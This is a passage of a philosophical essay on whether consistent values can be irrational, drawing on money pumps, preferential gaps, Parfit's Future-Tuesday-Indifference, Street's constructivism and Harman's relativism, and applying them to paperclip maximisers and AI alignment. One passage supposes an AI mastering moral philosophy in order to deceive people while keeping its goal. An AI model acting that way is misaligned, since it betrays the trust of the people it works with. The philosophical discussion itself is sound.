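Suppose the paperclip maximiser can choose between four billion paperclips for certain and a gamble with an even chance of ten billion or none. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 billion = 5 billion, so the maximiser takes it. A philanthropist whose utility function counts lives saved can choose between saving 400 people for certain and a gamble with an even chance of saving 1,000 or none. Her gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so she takes it too.

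Both of them satisfy every axiom. Completeness holds because, given any two averages, either one is larger or they are equal. Transitivity holds because if one average is at least as large as a second, and the second is at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third. For independence, suppose that EU(X) is greater than EU(Y). If we multiply both by a probability p above zero and add (1 − p) × EU(Z) to each, the side with X is still larger. Continuity holds because an average changes smoothly as the probabilities change. None of this depends on what u counts, so an agent that counted anything else would also satisfy the axioms. If we put a minus sign in front of the philanthropist's utility function, we get someone who wants as few people as possible to be saved and is just as consistent.

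The axioms can also count against people with kinder values than the maximiser's. A more cautious philanthropist might rather save 1,000 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 3,000, because she can't bear to risk saving nobody. When both options might save nobody, she prefers a one-in-three chance of saving 3,000 to a two-in-three chance of saving 1,000. Gustafsson gives the same example with millions of dollars, and many people find both preferences natural. But together they violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an added one-in-three chance of saving nobody.

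He argues that someone could exploit her as well. Suppose her riskier project needs a committee's approval, which it has a two-thirds chance of getting. She knows that if the committee approves it, she will be able to switch to the safer project and will do so. She currently prefers the riskier one, so she pays a fee to remove the option to switch. She could have kept the riskier project without paying by not switching later.

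This may be a fault or a sensible precaution against a change of heart. Either way, the criticism applies to the cautious philanthropist and not to the paperclip maximiser, which ranks its options by the average number of paperclips they would produce. That should discourage anyone who hoped consistency would favour humane values.

### The cycle that vanishes

Even the objection to plain cycles needs an assumption about what counts as the same outcome. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme from moderate followers of Hume. An extreme Humean holds only that no preference is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about individual preferences but thinks some combinations are irrational, including circular ones. The moderate position appeals to anyone who wants a neutral standard, because it lets them criticise people without telling them what to want, but Broome argues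 that it is unstable.

His example is a man called Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to refuse the mountains. These preferences seem circular, but most people will see nothing wrong with Maurice. For him, staying at home after refusing Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing the mountains, because only the second makes him a coward. His preferences are no longer circular once we treat these as different outcomes.

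The trader can use the same defence. She can insist that having A after refusing B is a different outcome from having A after refusing C. If she does this for all three paintings, there are six outcomes instead of three. Each appears in only one of her three choices between pairs, so no set of choices between pairs could form a cycle. As Filipović notes in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Broome worries that describing outcomes this finely can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.

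The loss of three dollars doesn't by itself show that the trader wasted her money by her own standards. People pay three dollars to ride a carousel and get off where they got on, and nobody tells them that they have wasted theirs. If the trader really valued turning down one painting for another, she would have got three things she wanted.

Broome's remedy is to count outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would then count as a difference, but merely having refused C would not. A moderate Humean can't accept this remedy, because it would make caring about the mere refusal irrational in itself, and she holds that no single preference is irrational. Broome concludes that she must either give up her objection to cycles or stop being a Humean.

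The Humean has a good reply, which is to ask what the trader actually cares about instead of what she may care about. If she is indifferent to which painting she refused, her preferences really are circular, and she can't escape the criticism by inventing a concern she doesn't have. Maurice does care about cowardice, so his preferences aren't circular. This reply keeps the requirement from being empty, but it also makes the criticism much harder to apply. An evaluator who sees only the swaps can't tell the two cases apart, just as one who sees only a record of choices can't tell whether someone wants tea. A trader who did care about which painting she refused, for no reason anyone else could understand, would have done nothing wrong.

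Gustafsson sides with Broome. He treats two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one has kept to a plan or fallen victim to a money pump. By Wednesday, he says, what the trader could have had on Monday is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of decision, which would place no such limits on preferences.

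The limits Gustafsson needs are modest, and a human and a maximiser could probably agree on them for a trader with three paintings. Agreement is harder when the past matters to people for ordinary reasons. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered a large apple and a small one, he takes the small one, so as not to be greedy. A human host would see good manners, while an evaluator who cared only about fruit would see circular preferences and might try to profit by trading with him. Both can apply the rule against cycles correctly, but they first have to decide whether greed is a difference that matters, which the rule doesn't settle.

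### Agents with gaps

Thornley raises a different difficulty, that an agent can violate the axioms without being exploitable. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her take it. But she may well still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

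A dealer might try to pump her for money. She starts with the egg, and he offers to swap it for the album. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. He then offers the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg with a dollar less, so she may accept again, and she ends up paying a dollar for an egg she already had. But her preferences don't force her to make either swap. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she follows this policy, then after turning down the egg she won't accept the egg with a dollar less, so she keeps the album and loses nothing.

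Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, provided that the agent can look ahead, knows what offers are coming and has transitive strict preferences. The agent never has to act against a preference, because the policy only settles choices that its preferences leave open. The trader with three paintings, by contrast, could stick to a plan only by refusing something she wanted more.

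Gustafsson had considered a rule of this sort, on which people follow a plan unless they prefer not to. He grants that if rationality required the rule, it would block his argument for completeness, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. When the dealer makes his second offer, the woman can no longer have the egg for free. She can only choose between the album and the egg with a dollar less, and since she prefers neither, Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking the egg. He shows that without the rule, a longer series of offers would lead her to pay at the outset for something she could have kept.

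Gustafsson and Thornley disagree partly because Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what advanced artificial agents will do. AI researchers have often claimed that theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a worse strategy than one it could have followed. Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and money pump arguments need further assumptions that could be false. An artificial agent could follow the policy whether or not rationality required it to.

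Gustafsson's argument seems weak as a criticism of the woman. She foresees the pump, avoids it and gives up nothing she wanted more than what she ends up with. Faulting her requires the further claim that her past choices shouldn't affect what she does now. Incomplete preferences are also ubiquitous in ordinary life, according to Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), who argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* for revising decision theory so that it can advise people who have them.

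Continuity is even harder to defend with a money pump. The person who would accept no risk of death for a second chocolate bar will pay a fixed price, say a cent, to remove any such risk, even one in a trillion. This may be foolish, but her cent removes the risk, so paying it isn't a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson himself describes his argument for continuity as almost, but not quite, a money-pump argument. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Adam Bales goes further. According to Harris's summary, Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of an agent that did maximise it.

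Thornley points out that Gustafsson's case for the remaining axioms relies on completeness, so it is weaker if completeness fails. But Gustafsson's argument against plain cycles doesn't need completeness, so it still applies to the trader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who cares only about the paintings and her money.

### Why be consistent?

The trader might accept all this and still ask why she should care. If she doesn't mind losing money, the money-pump argument doesn't apply to her, because it assumed that she would rather have three dollars than not. If she does mind, she has a reason to avoid dealers, and perhaps to sort out her preferences when a dealer is near. But that reason depends on her wanting the money, so it is not yet a reason to be consistent for its own sake.

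*Practical reason* distinguishes rationality from normativity, which concerns what people have reason to do or ought to do. The phrase "practical reason" can mean either, and Broome thinks philosophers often confuse them. If they are distinct, the trader's preferences could be irrational even if she has no reason to change them, just as Ravi may have no reason to make his beliefs about taxes fit together.

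Some philosophers hope to close this gap by showing that certain norms come with being an agent. *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011) describes this view, constitutivism, as the hope of grounding normativity in norms, aims or motives constitutive of action and agency. Its best-known defenders are Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman. Korsgaard compares an action to a house. A house is for shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house whatever its owner's taste. If action has a purpose in the same way, an action that fails to achieve that purpose is bad as an action, without appeal to an outside standard.

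The modest version of constitutivism yields only norms about means and ends. Having an end, as opposed to idly wishing for something, is at least partly a matter of being disposed to take the means to it. Something that never took the means to anything, like the perfectly bad chooser of drinks, would have no ends and so wouldn't be an agent. Any agent must therefore be at least roughly responsive to the norm of taking effective means, and when it doesn't follow that norm, it fails at something it was already trying to do.

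It is less clear that this covers consistency between ends. The trader pursues each painting competently, and most people are agents even though their many ends don't quite fit together. But someone whose preferences were circular about everything could hardly pursue anything for long, so some consistency does seem to be part of having ends.

### From agency to morality

Korsgaard's more ambitious argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a reason. She thinks reasons come from the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being somebody's mother or belonging to a profession. A person can give up any one of these identities but not all of them, because she would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She needs them because she is a reflective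 creature who acts for reasons, which Korsgaard calls her humanity. Korsgaard argues that a person who values anything must therefore also value her own humanity.

That would give each person a reason to value her own humanity, but Korsgaard also has to show that each person has reason to value everyone else's. She argues that reasons are essentially public, as the meanings of words are. If the pain in my foot is a reason for me to move it, it is also a reason for you to stop standing on it. She concludes that each of us must respect the other's humanity, and that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to something like Kant's moral law. In later work she describes action as self-constitution, in which people make themselves into unified authors of what they do, and argues that only someone acting on principles that could hold for everybody fully succeeds at this.

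If the argument worked, it would give us a standard that was independent of the parties' values and still binding on them. Acting for reasons would by itself commit the maximiser to respecting people.

But the maximiser seems able to stop at several points in the argument. It could step back from each impulse, ask whether to act on it and always decide by the number of paperclips that would result. It would value its own reflective nature only as a means, as it values its power supply, and it doesn't seem to overlook anything by doing so. It would willingly melt itself down if its casing were the last usable steel in the world. Requiring principles that could hold for everybody wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, since it wants everybody to make as many paperclips as possible.

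The claim that reasons are public is the most important one for getting from self-regard to morality, and also the easiest to resist. The maximiser can fully understand that the human's wish for a bridge is a reason for the human to build one, without having that reason itself. Similarly, a chess player can see what her opponent is trying to do without sharing the goal.

Korsgaard could answer that something unable to question its only goal isn't an agent in her sense, and so isn't a counterexample. That protects the argument, but it also means the argument doesn't apply to the maximiser, which would go on making paperclips without being an agent in that sense.

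### The shmagent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, turns this possibility into a general objection. He imagines a "shmagent", a being as similar to an agent as possible but without whatever aim is constitutive of agency. If Korsgaard is right that agents necessarily aim at self-constitution, the shmagent's behaviour is defective as action. But the shmagent can reply that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead, however people classify it, and ask why it should be an agent.

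Enoch compares agency to chess. Even if playing chess requires trying to checkmate your opponent, you have a reason to try only if you have a reason to play chess rather than a similar game with different aims. In the same way, a norm built into agency gives reasons only to those who have a reason to be agents. Without such a reason, the shmagent can ignore the norm. If there is one, it must come from outside agency, so constitutivism hasn't explained where reasons come from.

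Constitutivists usually reply that agents cannot opt out of agency. Anyone who asks for a reason, considers the answer and decides whether to accept it is already acting as an agent. A shmagent that asked why it should be an agent would therefore already be one, and the norms of agency would already apply to it. A being that really stood outside agency would not ask for reasons.

This shows that the shmagent's question is odd, but it doesn't quite answer it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day can't leave the game, but he may still have no reason to try to win. If being unable to stop playing doesn't give him a reason to play well, it is hard to see why being unable to stop being an agent would give anyone a reason to be a good one. The shmagent also doesn't have to be the one asking, since someone who is certainly an agent can ask whether the shmagent's indifference is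 a mistake.

Some constitutivists have therefore looked for a reply that doesn't depend on our being unable to stop being agents. Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks both sides are wrong about where the authority of agency's norm comes from, and that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection as a result. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems plausible, since a hungry woman has a reason to eat without first having to find a reason for having been born. Enoch's demand for a prior reason to be an agent may be too strong.

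Even so, the reply only helps with norms that really do belong to agency, and constitutivists face a trade-off in deciding which norms those are. If agency requires only having ends and taking means to them, hardly anything that matters to an evaluator could fall outside it. A shmagent without that aim wouldn't threaten anyone's bridge, because it wouldn't be trying to get anything. But the maximiser already obeys the norms that follow from this definition. If agency requires valuing humanity, the norms have plenty of moral content, but a being could lack that aim completely and still run a steel industry. People would have every reason to worry about such a capable shmagent, but they couldn't show that it was making a mistake by its own standards.

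The modest norms are worth having because they allow a human and a maximiser to criticise a trader who pays three dollars to get her own painting back, and to criticise each other if either wastes steel. To count as an agent in the loose sense that covers them both, the maximiser has to use effective means and be consistent enough not to trade in circles. It would do both without persuasion because it would get more paperclips, and the human who wants the bridge has no complaint about its efficiency.

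## A man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays: whether consistent values can be irrational

The dealer could criticise the trader only because the trader's preferences conflicted with one another. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit looked for a fault that doesn't depend on conflict. He imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds its pains as much as anyone would. Parfit called this Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

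Suppose that on Sunday a clinic lets the man choose between two equally beneficial operations, an agonising one on Tuesday and a mildly painful one on Wednesday. Call the agony 100 units of pain and the mild pain 1. Most people would choose Wednesday. He gives Tuesday's pain a weight of zero, so he compares 0 with 1 and chooses Tuesday.

The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt him, and how much. He doesn't think Tuesdays are holy or lucky, and he knows that the calendar is a convention. Parfit adds these details to stop a follower of Hume from tracing any fault to a false belief. If there is a fault, it must be in what the man cares about.

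### Two complaints about Tuesday

Parfit is tolerant of odd desires. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and some can't bear squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. He calls none of this irrational. A person may even have grounds for choosing the worse of two pains, such as penance or a wish to become tougher. He also borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because he likes the idea, and calls this desire "an excellent whim".

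The man who prefers Tuesday's agony can't offer anything similar. He can say only that it will be on a Tuesday, which Parfit thinks is no reason at all. Parfit concludes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

He also complains that the man draws an arbitrary line, and compares him with two other imaginary people. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. The other gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home but won't help those a quarter of a mile further out. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), likewise faults the Tuesday man for discriminating arbitrarily between days.

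The complaint about arbitrariness is weaker than it looks, because the man could answer it by ceasing to care about any future pain. He would then treat all days alike, though he would probably die within a month. Hauke replies in *Against Subjectivism* that this would only make the same error worse, since consistency isn't enough to make someone rational. That seems right if pain gives people reasons to avoid it, but the reply then depends on that claim about pain and no longer on his singling out Tuesdays. As with the trader's three paintings, the demand to treat like cases alike doesn't determine which preference to give up.

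It is also unclear how many people the complaint covers. Most of us mind a pain this afternoon more than the same pain next month. In *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit compared this habit with Tuesday indifference, pointing out that a more distant pain will be no less painful, and no less ours, when it comes. In 1984 he had been more cautious, allowing that one might defend caring less about what is further off, because the concern then fades gradually instead of stopping at a line. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought equal concern for all parts of one's life was central to the ordinary idea of pursuing pleasure rationally. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong about this, because most people have strong preferences that conflict with equal concern. If unequal concern for different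 times were irrational in itself, nearly everyone would be irrational, and the Tuesday man would just be an unusual case.

### Agony that nobody wants to avoid

Parfit later used a simpler case against subjectivism, the view that all of an agent's reasons for acting come from its desires. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines someone who knows he will be in agony unless he acts to prevent it. Even after careful thought about all the facts, this person has no desire to avoid the agony, and it won't interfere with anything else he wants. Parfit thinks the person obviously still has a reason to avoid it. Subjectivism implies that he doesn't, so Parfit rejects it.

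This argument assumes that only present desires count. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, says it threatens versions of subjectivism that base present reasons on present desires. A subjectivist could also count future desires. David Sobel does this with his "transfer principle", under which anyone who will later have a reason to get something already has a reason to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will want his agony to stop, so on Sunday he has a reason to book the Wednesday operation. Sobel can therefore criticise the choice without claiming that pain is bad regardless of what anyone wants.

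Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, doubts that a subjectivist is entitled to this principle. Sobel defends it by saying that those who follow it serve their own concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns should count now. The fact that the person on Tuesday will be the same person doesn't help either. Shemmer writes that my birthday in ten years will be mine, but I have no reason to celebrate it today. He also describes someone who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money. It isn't obvious that this person must start working towards the fortune now, when he sees nothing attractive in that life.

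Shemmer thinks that future reasons sometimes count in the present and sometimes don't, and that people aren't irrational for treating them differently. This sensibly describes how people behave, but it is hardest to accept that future reasons might not count when the future holds agony.

### Making the man coherent

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, defended the man in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She is a constructivist, and holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's values and the facts. Unlike Korsgaard, she doesn't think that being an agent commits anyone to particular values. Her view therefore implies that if the man's values are consistent and favour having his pain on a Tuesday, he has reason to choose Tuesday. She accepts this, and tries to show that it seems absurd only because we haven't imagined the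 man properly.

Chappell separates two versions of the case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In Parfit's original version, the man's concerns change at midnight, so his earlier and later selves have conflicting preferences. On Monday he would pay the clinic a dollar to move a mildly painful operation on Wednesday to an agonising slot on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay another dollar to move it back. He would then have his original appointment and two dollars less, rather like the trader with her painting. If he foresaw his change of mind, he might have himself locked in the clinic on Monday night. We may think him irrational because of this conflict, or feel that he is mistreating his Tuesday self, without objecting to the indifference itself.

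In Street's other version the man, called Indy, has the same preferences all week, including on Tuesdays. Some peculiar evolutionary history has given him a regular cycle in which, for one day in seven, he feels pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. The pain is there, but he stays calm. We can write his utility function as

U = −Σ w(d) × pain(d),

where the weight w(d) is 0 if the day d is a Tuesday and 1 otherwise. If he ranks gambles by their expected utility, he satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the clinic can't make money by rescheduling him. Nothing he wants or believes counts against his choice. Street's conclusion is that he is very strange but is making no mistake.

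### Does Indy suffer?

Chappell thinks Indy seems sane for the wrong reason. Tuesdays feel different to Indy. Even in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. So he may just prefer to have his pain when it won't make him suffer, which is as sensible as a woman seeing her dentist on Tuesdays because her jaw goes numb then.

Chappell therefore proposes a third version, a man whose mind works the same way all week and who is indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If this man wrongly believes it is Wednesday, a Tuesday pain will be as agonising for him as any other. To test whether Indy shares this man's indifference, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, which the machine will inflict after convincing him that it is Wednesday, so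 that he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable, and Chappell concludes that real Tuesday indifference seems as irrational as ever.

This is a good objection to using Indy to make us comfortable with Tuesday indifference. It does less to show that someone who chooses Tuesday has made a mistake, because here Chappell relies on the intuition that Street questions. Street could accept that her eccentric chooses the machine on Tuesday and say that her theory never depended on his seeming reasonable to us.

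But the man in the machine may not be fully coherent, since he will beg for the agony to stop. Sobel holds that disliking a state is part of what makes it agony, and that disliking is a kind of desire. If so, the man wants the agony to stop while he is in it, even though the attitude he formed on Sunday dismisses it. Street might say that he begs only because someone has lied to him about the date, and that he would not mind if he knew it. But then learning the date would turn him into something like Indy, and his pain would no longer amount to agony. If he would still hate it after learning the date, his dislike and his indifference conflict, and coherence alone doesn't determine which should give way. Most of us side with the dislike because we sympathize with the screaming man, and that sympathy is not a neutral standard.

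### Caligula

The same reasoning applies to people who are dangerous to others. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has thought everything through and has his facts right. Street counts him, like Indy, as an ideally coherent eccentric, so on her view he has reason to torture people.

Most people find this much harder to accept than her verdict on Indy, who hurts nobody else. Imagining Caligula in detail makes it a little easier. The historical emperor presumably wanted safety, admiration and good food, and his cruelty may have kept him from getting some of them. Gibbard's Caligula wants such things only as means to making others suffer. He would willingly have himself tortured if it distressed enough onlookers. He is so unlike any tyrant we know that our confidence about what tyrants have reason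 to do may not apply to him.

Street also separates moral reasons from reasons overall, according to a commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013). One could then call Caligula's conduct wicked without claiming that he has a reason to stop. The commenter finds it implausible that Caligula's wickedness depends on anyone's attitudes, and suggests that a constructivist might treat moral truths as independent of all attitudes while denying that they give everyone reasons. We could then condemn Caligula in the ordinary sense, but the standard we used wouldn't be binding on him.

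In reply, exapologist prefers to tie reasons to the species. Evolution gave human beings certain basic values, which could have been different, and those values give humans reasons that don't depend on a passing wish. This might allow us to say that a human Caligula was going wrong as a human. Those values would give a paperclip maximiser no reason to do anything, since it isn't human.

### What the intuitions are worth

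Parfit's case depends heavily on our finding the Tuesday man crazy. Street had already made an argument that would make this reaction poor evidence in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argued against realism about value, the claim that some things are good, or are reasons, independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes. Moral realism is the part of this view that concerns morality.

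Street begins from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People almost everywhere think they should avoid injury and look after their children, and creatures that thought otherwise would have left fewer descendants. The realist then has to explain how selection is related to the independent truths about value. If they are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for selection to have pushed us towards those truths. If they are related, the natural suggestion is that our ancestors survived because they could detect the truths. Street thinks a simpler scientific explanation is better. Parents who felt they had reason to feed their children had more surviving children, and we can explain this without supposing that the feeling was correct. She avoids the problem because she thinks truths about value depend on what creatures value to begin with.

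An ancestor who didn't care on Sunday whether a leopard would maul him on Tuesday would have taken fewer precautions against leopards. Selection can therefore explain why hardly anyone is indifferent to future Tuesdays, and why such a person seems mad to us, whether or not he is making a mistake. It can also explain our horror at Caligula, who would have been dangerous to live with in a small band of hunters.

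A realist could reply that pain moves animals to avoid it whether or not they have beliefs about reasons. A rabbit runs from a fox without judging that it ought to. If the belief that pain is worth avoiding added nothing to survival, selection may not have produced it. But the belief could easily have grown out of the urge to avoid pain, since a creature with a strong urge to avoid something would naturally think it worth avoiding. Selection would then have shaped the belief indirectly.

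People can also reason their way to conclusions that selection would not have favoured. Selection presumably gave us our bias towards the near, since an animal that might not live until next year does well to care more about today, but many writers think the bias is irrational. Street also has an answer to this, which is that when people reflect on a value, they judge it by other values that selection shaped too. Critics of the bias, for example, still assume that pain matters.

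Her argument seems to affect one of Parfit's complaints more than the other. Noticing that two cases are alike is useful for tracking animals and doing arithmetic, not just for thinking about pain, so we have some reason to trust our judgment that Tuesday is like Wednesday. The claim that pain is worth avoiding looks more vulnerable, since natural selection would have made us believe it. Parfit needs both, because the complaint about arbitrariness fails without the claim about pain.

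If the evolutionary argument succeeds, it removes a piece of evidence that the Tuesday man is irrational, but it doesn't show that he is rational. It is uncontroversial that a fully coherent eccentric makes no mistake by his own standards. To conclude that he makes no mistake at all, Street also needs the premise that there are no other standards, which Parfit denies.

### If Parfit is right

Suppose a hospital's scheduling system aims to minimise patients' suffering but gives no weight to pain on Tuesdays. It fills every Tuesday with operations and saves the anaesthetic for the rest of the week. The patients would call it misaligned. On Parfit's view, the system's values are themselves irrational, even if it makes no arithmetic errors and wastes no anaesthetic. He would therefore reject the defence an engineer might offer, that the system reasons perfectly and merely has the wrong values.

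Judging the system irrational would still be different from judging it misaligned. A hospital director who was also indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays might consider the system perfectly aligned with him, though Parfit would call them both irrational. If the director cared only about costs, a system that gave equal weight to everybody's pain on every day might be misaligned with him without being irrational.

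It is less clear how many worrying values Parfit's verdict covers. He wrote in 1984 that having no concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". On that view, a maximiser that was merely indifferent to people might be no more irrational than a selfish human. Its desire for paperclips might still be irrational, because Parfit also held that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. But deciding what is worth wanting takes judgement, and Parfit's own judgements can be surprising. He praises the wish for parsley on the moon but calls parsley in the sea "a poor whim". Two philosophers might disagree about such cases, so we can hardly expect a human and a maximiser to agree on whether paperclips are worth wanting.

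Humans and ordinary paperclip maximisers might both find it pointless for a maximiser to count only the paperclips made on days other than Tuesday. This shared judgement comes closer to a neutral criticism, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to use the steel for a bridge instead of paperclips. The eccentric maximiser could also ask why a pointless exception is any worse than a pointless goal.

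### Would a capable AI notice?

If some values are irrational, perhaps a sufficiently intelligent AI would see this and give them up. Proponents of this idea argue that the ability to reason is general. An AI able to take over the world would have to master mathematics and many other fields, and it would be odd if it could discover deep truths in all of them but not about what is worth doing. On this view, the AI would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is and, with enough reflection, that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more modest claim. He accepts that an AI could master moral philosophy in order to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal, but he denies that this possibility is trivial.

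The Tuesday man is an awkward example for this argument because Parfit stipulates that he already knows all the relevant facts, so he wouldn't learn anything new about pain or calendars by becoming more intelligent. He would have to see that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and it isn't obvious how greater intelligence would help him see this. People can often find a mistake in mathematics by deriving a contradiction, but an ideally coherent eccentric's values don't contain one. A realist may believe that some minds can simply see such truths, but she would then need to explain why intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, should bring this ability. If she defines a very intelligent agent as one that responds correctly to reasons, she assumes her conclusion.

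An AI might also recognise the irrationality and carry on, as many smokers do. Bostrom makes this point in defending the orthogonality thesis. He suggests that a strong enough standing desire could motivate an agent of any intelligence to do almost anything. Those who expect a capable AI to reform itself reply that such smokers are weak-willed and that a fully rational AI would not be. They also point out that developers train AI systems instead of writing fixed goals into them, so a system's early desires may be open to revision. That may be true, but revision could go in any direction, and philosophers disagree about whether a belief about reasons must be able to motivate the agent who holds it.

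The hospital's scheduling system could write an excellent essay arguing that Tuesdays are no different from other days and still book another operation for Tuesday. The language models in Zhou and Ackerman's study that wrote no better for the outcomes they ranked highly already behave a little like this.

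## Visitors with no concern for human life: whether reasons reach those who do not care

"Moral Relativism Defended", a 1975 article by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, describes intelligent beings from outer space who have no concern for human life or happiness. Unlike the man who ignores future Tuesdays, who will at least want his agony to stop once it starts, these beings would never come to mind the harm they did. If they learn that one of their plans will injure a human, that gives them no reason to change it.

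Harman thought it would be odd to say that the visitors ought not to injure us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack, though people could still judge them harshly, as dreadful enemies, and fight them. He held that "ought", used in this way, presupposes something that isn't true of the visitors. When Ann tells Bob that he ought to return a borrowed ladder, she implies that he has a reason to do so and that she endorses that reason. Harman called such remarks inner judgements. He analysed them as relating an agent, a kind of act, some considerations and the agent's motivating attitudes. Here Bob is the agent, returning the ladder is the act, his promise is the consideration, and the attitude is an intention to keep promises, which he shares with Ann. The visitors have no attitude that would give them a reason to spare Ann, so the presupposition is false if she tells them that they ought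 to.

Harman applied the same analysis to human beings. In his example, a contented killer works for a crime syndicate that has brought him up to respect its members and despise everyone else. On Harman's view, we misuse language if we say that it would be wrong of him to kill a bank manager, although we can call him a criminal and send the police after him. This is harder to accept than his conclusion about the visitors. Most English speakers call murder wrong without finding out what the murderer cares about, so an argument based only on how people use "ought" would be weak.

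### Right and wrong compared with motion

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman later presented relativism as primarily a claim about the world rather than about language. He compares right and wrong to motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her carriage and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. Similarly, he thinks an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, a set of moral demands. A framework applies to an agent only if the agent has strong reasons to follow it. Moral absolutism is the view that a single set of demands applies to everyone and that everyone has strong reasons to follow it.

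Relativism in this sense requires more than local variation. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but both may be subject to one principle, which is to drive on the side that law and custom designate (Harman 1978). The dispute is about ultimate demands, which no further moral demand explains. In Harman's definition, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* presents it, one person is subject to a moral demand that a second person is not, the second is still subject to some moral demands, and no deeper demand on both of them accounts for the difference.

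The visitors may not fit this definition. If no moral demands apply to them, just as none apply to a tiger or a flood, they show only that some agents fall outside morality. They would be better evidence for relativism if they had a morality that led them to keep their promises to one another and nurse their sick, but in which human injuries didn't count.

Harman has tried the example on students, describing Martians whom no human weapon can hurt and who have "no reason whatsoever" to spare people. Some students immediately say that it wouldn't be wrong of the Martians to harm humans. Others say that it would be wrong and that the Martians have a moral reason to refrain, but withdraw both claims when Harman reminds them that he stipulated the Martians have no reason. A more stubborn student replies that she took him to mean no reason of self-interest, and that she can't see how the Martians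 could lack a moral reason.

Harman concludes that the stubborn student is probably not a relativist. He is also inclined to think that only relativists would concede the point, but this seems doubtful. An absolutist could agree that if the Martians had no reason to spare people, it wouldn't be wrong for them to attack, while believing that they could never lack such a reason. She could agree in the same way that if seven were even, it would be divisible by two. The stubborn student has also found the weak point in the example. Harman can stipulate that the Martians don't care about people, but he also assumes that this leaves them with no reason to spare anyone, which an absolutist denies and which needs an argument.

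### Williams's argument

*Internal and external reasons*, by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, is the best-known discussion of whether people can have reasons to do things they do not care about. Williams distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if doing it would serve one of the person's motives. On the external reading, it can be true whatever their motives are.

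Williams interprets the internal reading broadly. A person's motives include loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects as well as desires, and they needn't be selfish. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink a glass of petrol that he mistakes for gin. People can also have reasons they don't know about, and they can find new ones by deliberating. Besides looking for means, they may work out how to fit two desires into one evening, decide which matters more to them, or imagine an outcome so vividly that they stop wanting it.

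A patient who refuses her medicine may therefore have an internal reason to take it, since at some level she probably wants to be well. But if she has no such wish, and would not acquire one however carefully she deliberated, Williams accepts that she has no internal reason to take it. Anyone who still says she has a reason must mean an external one.

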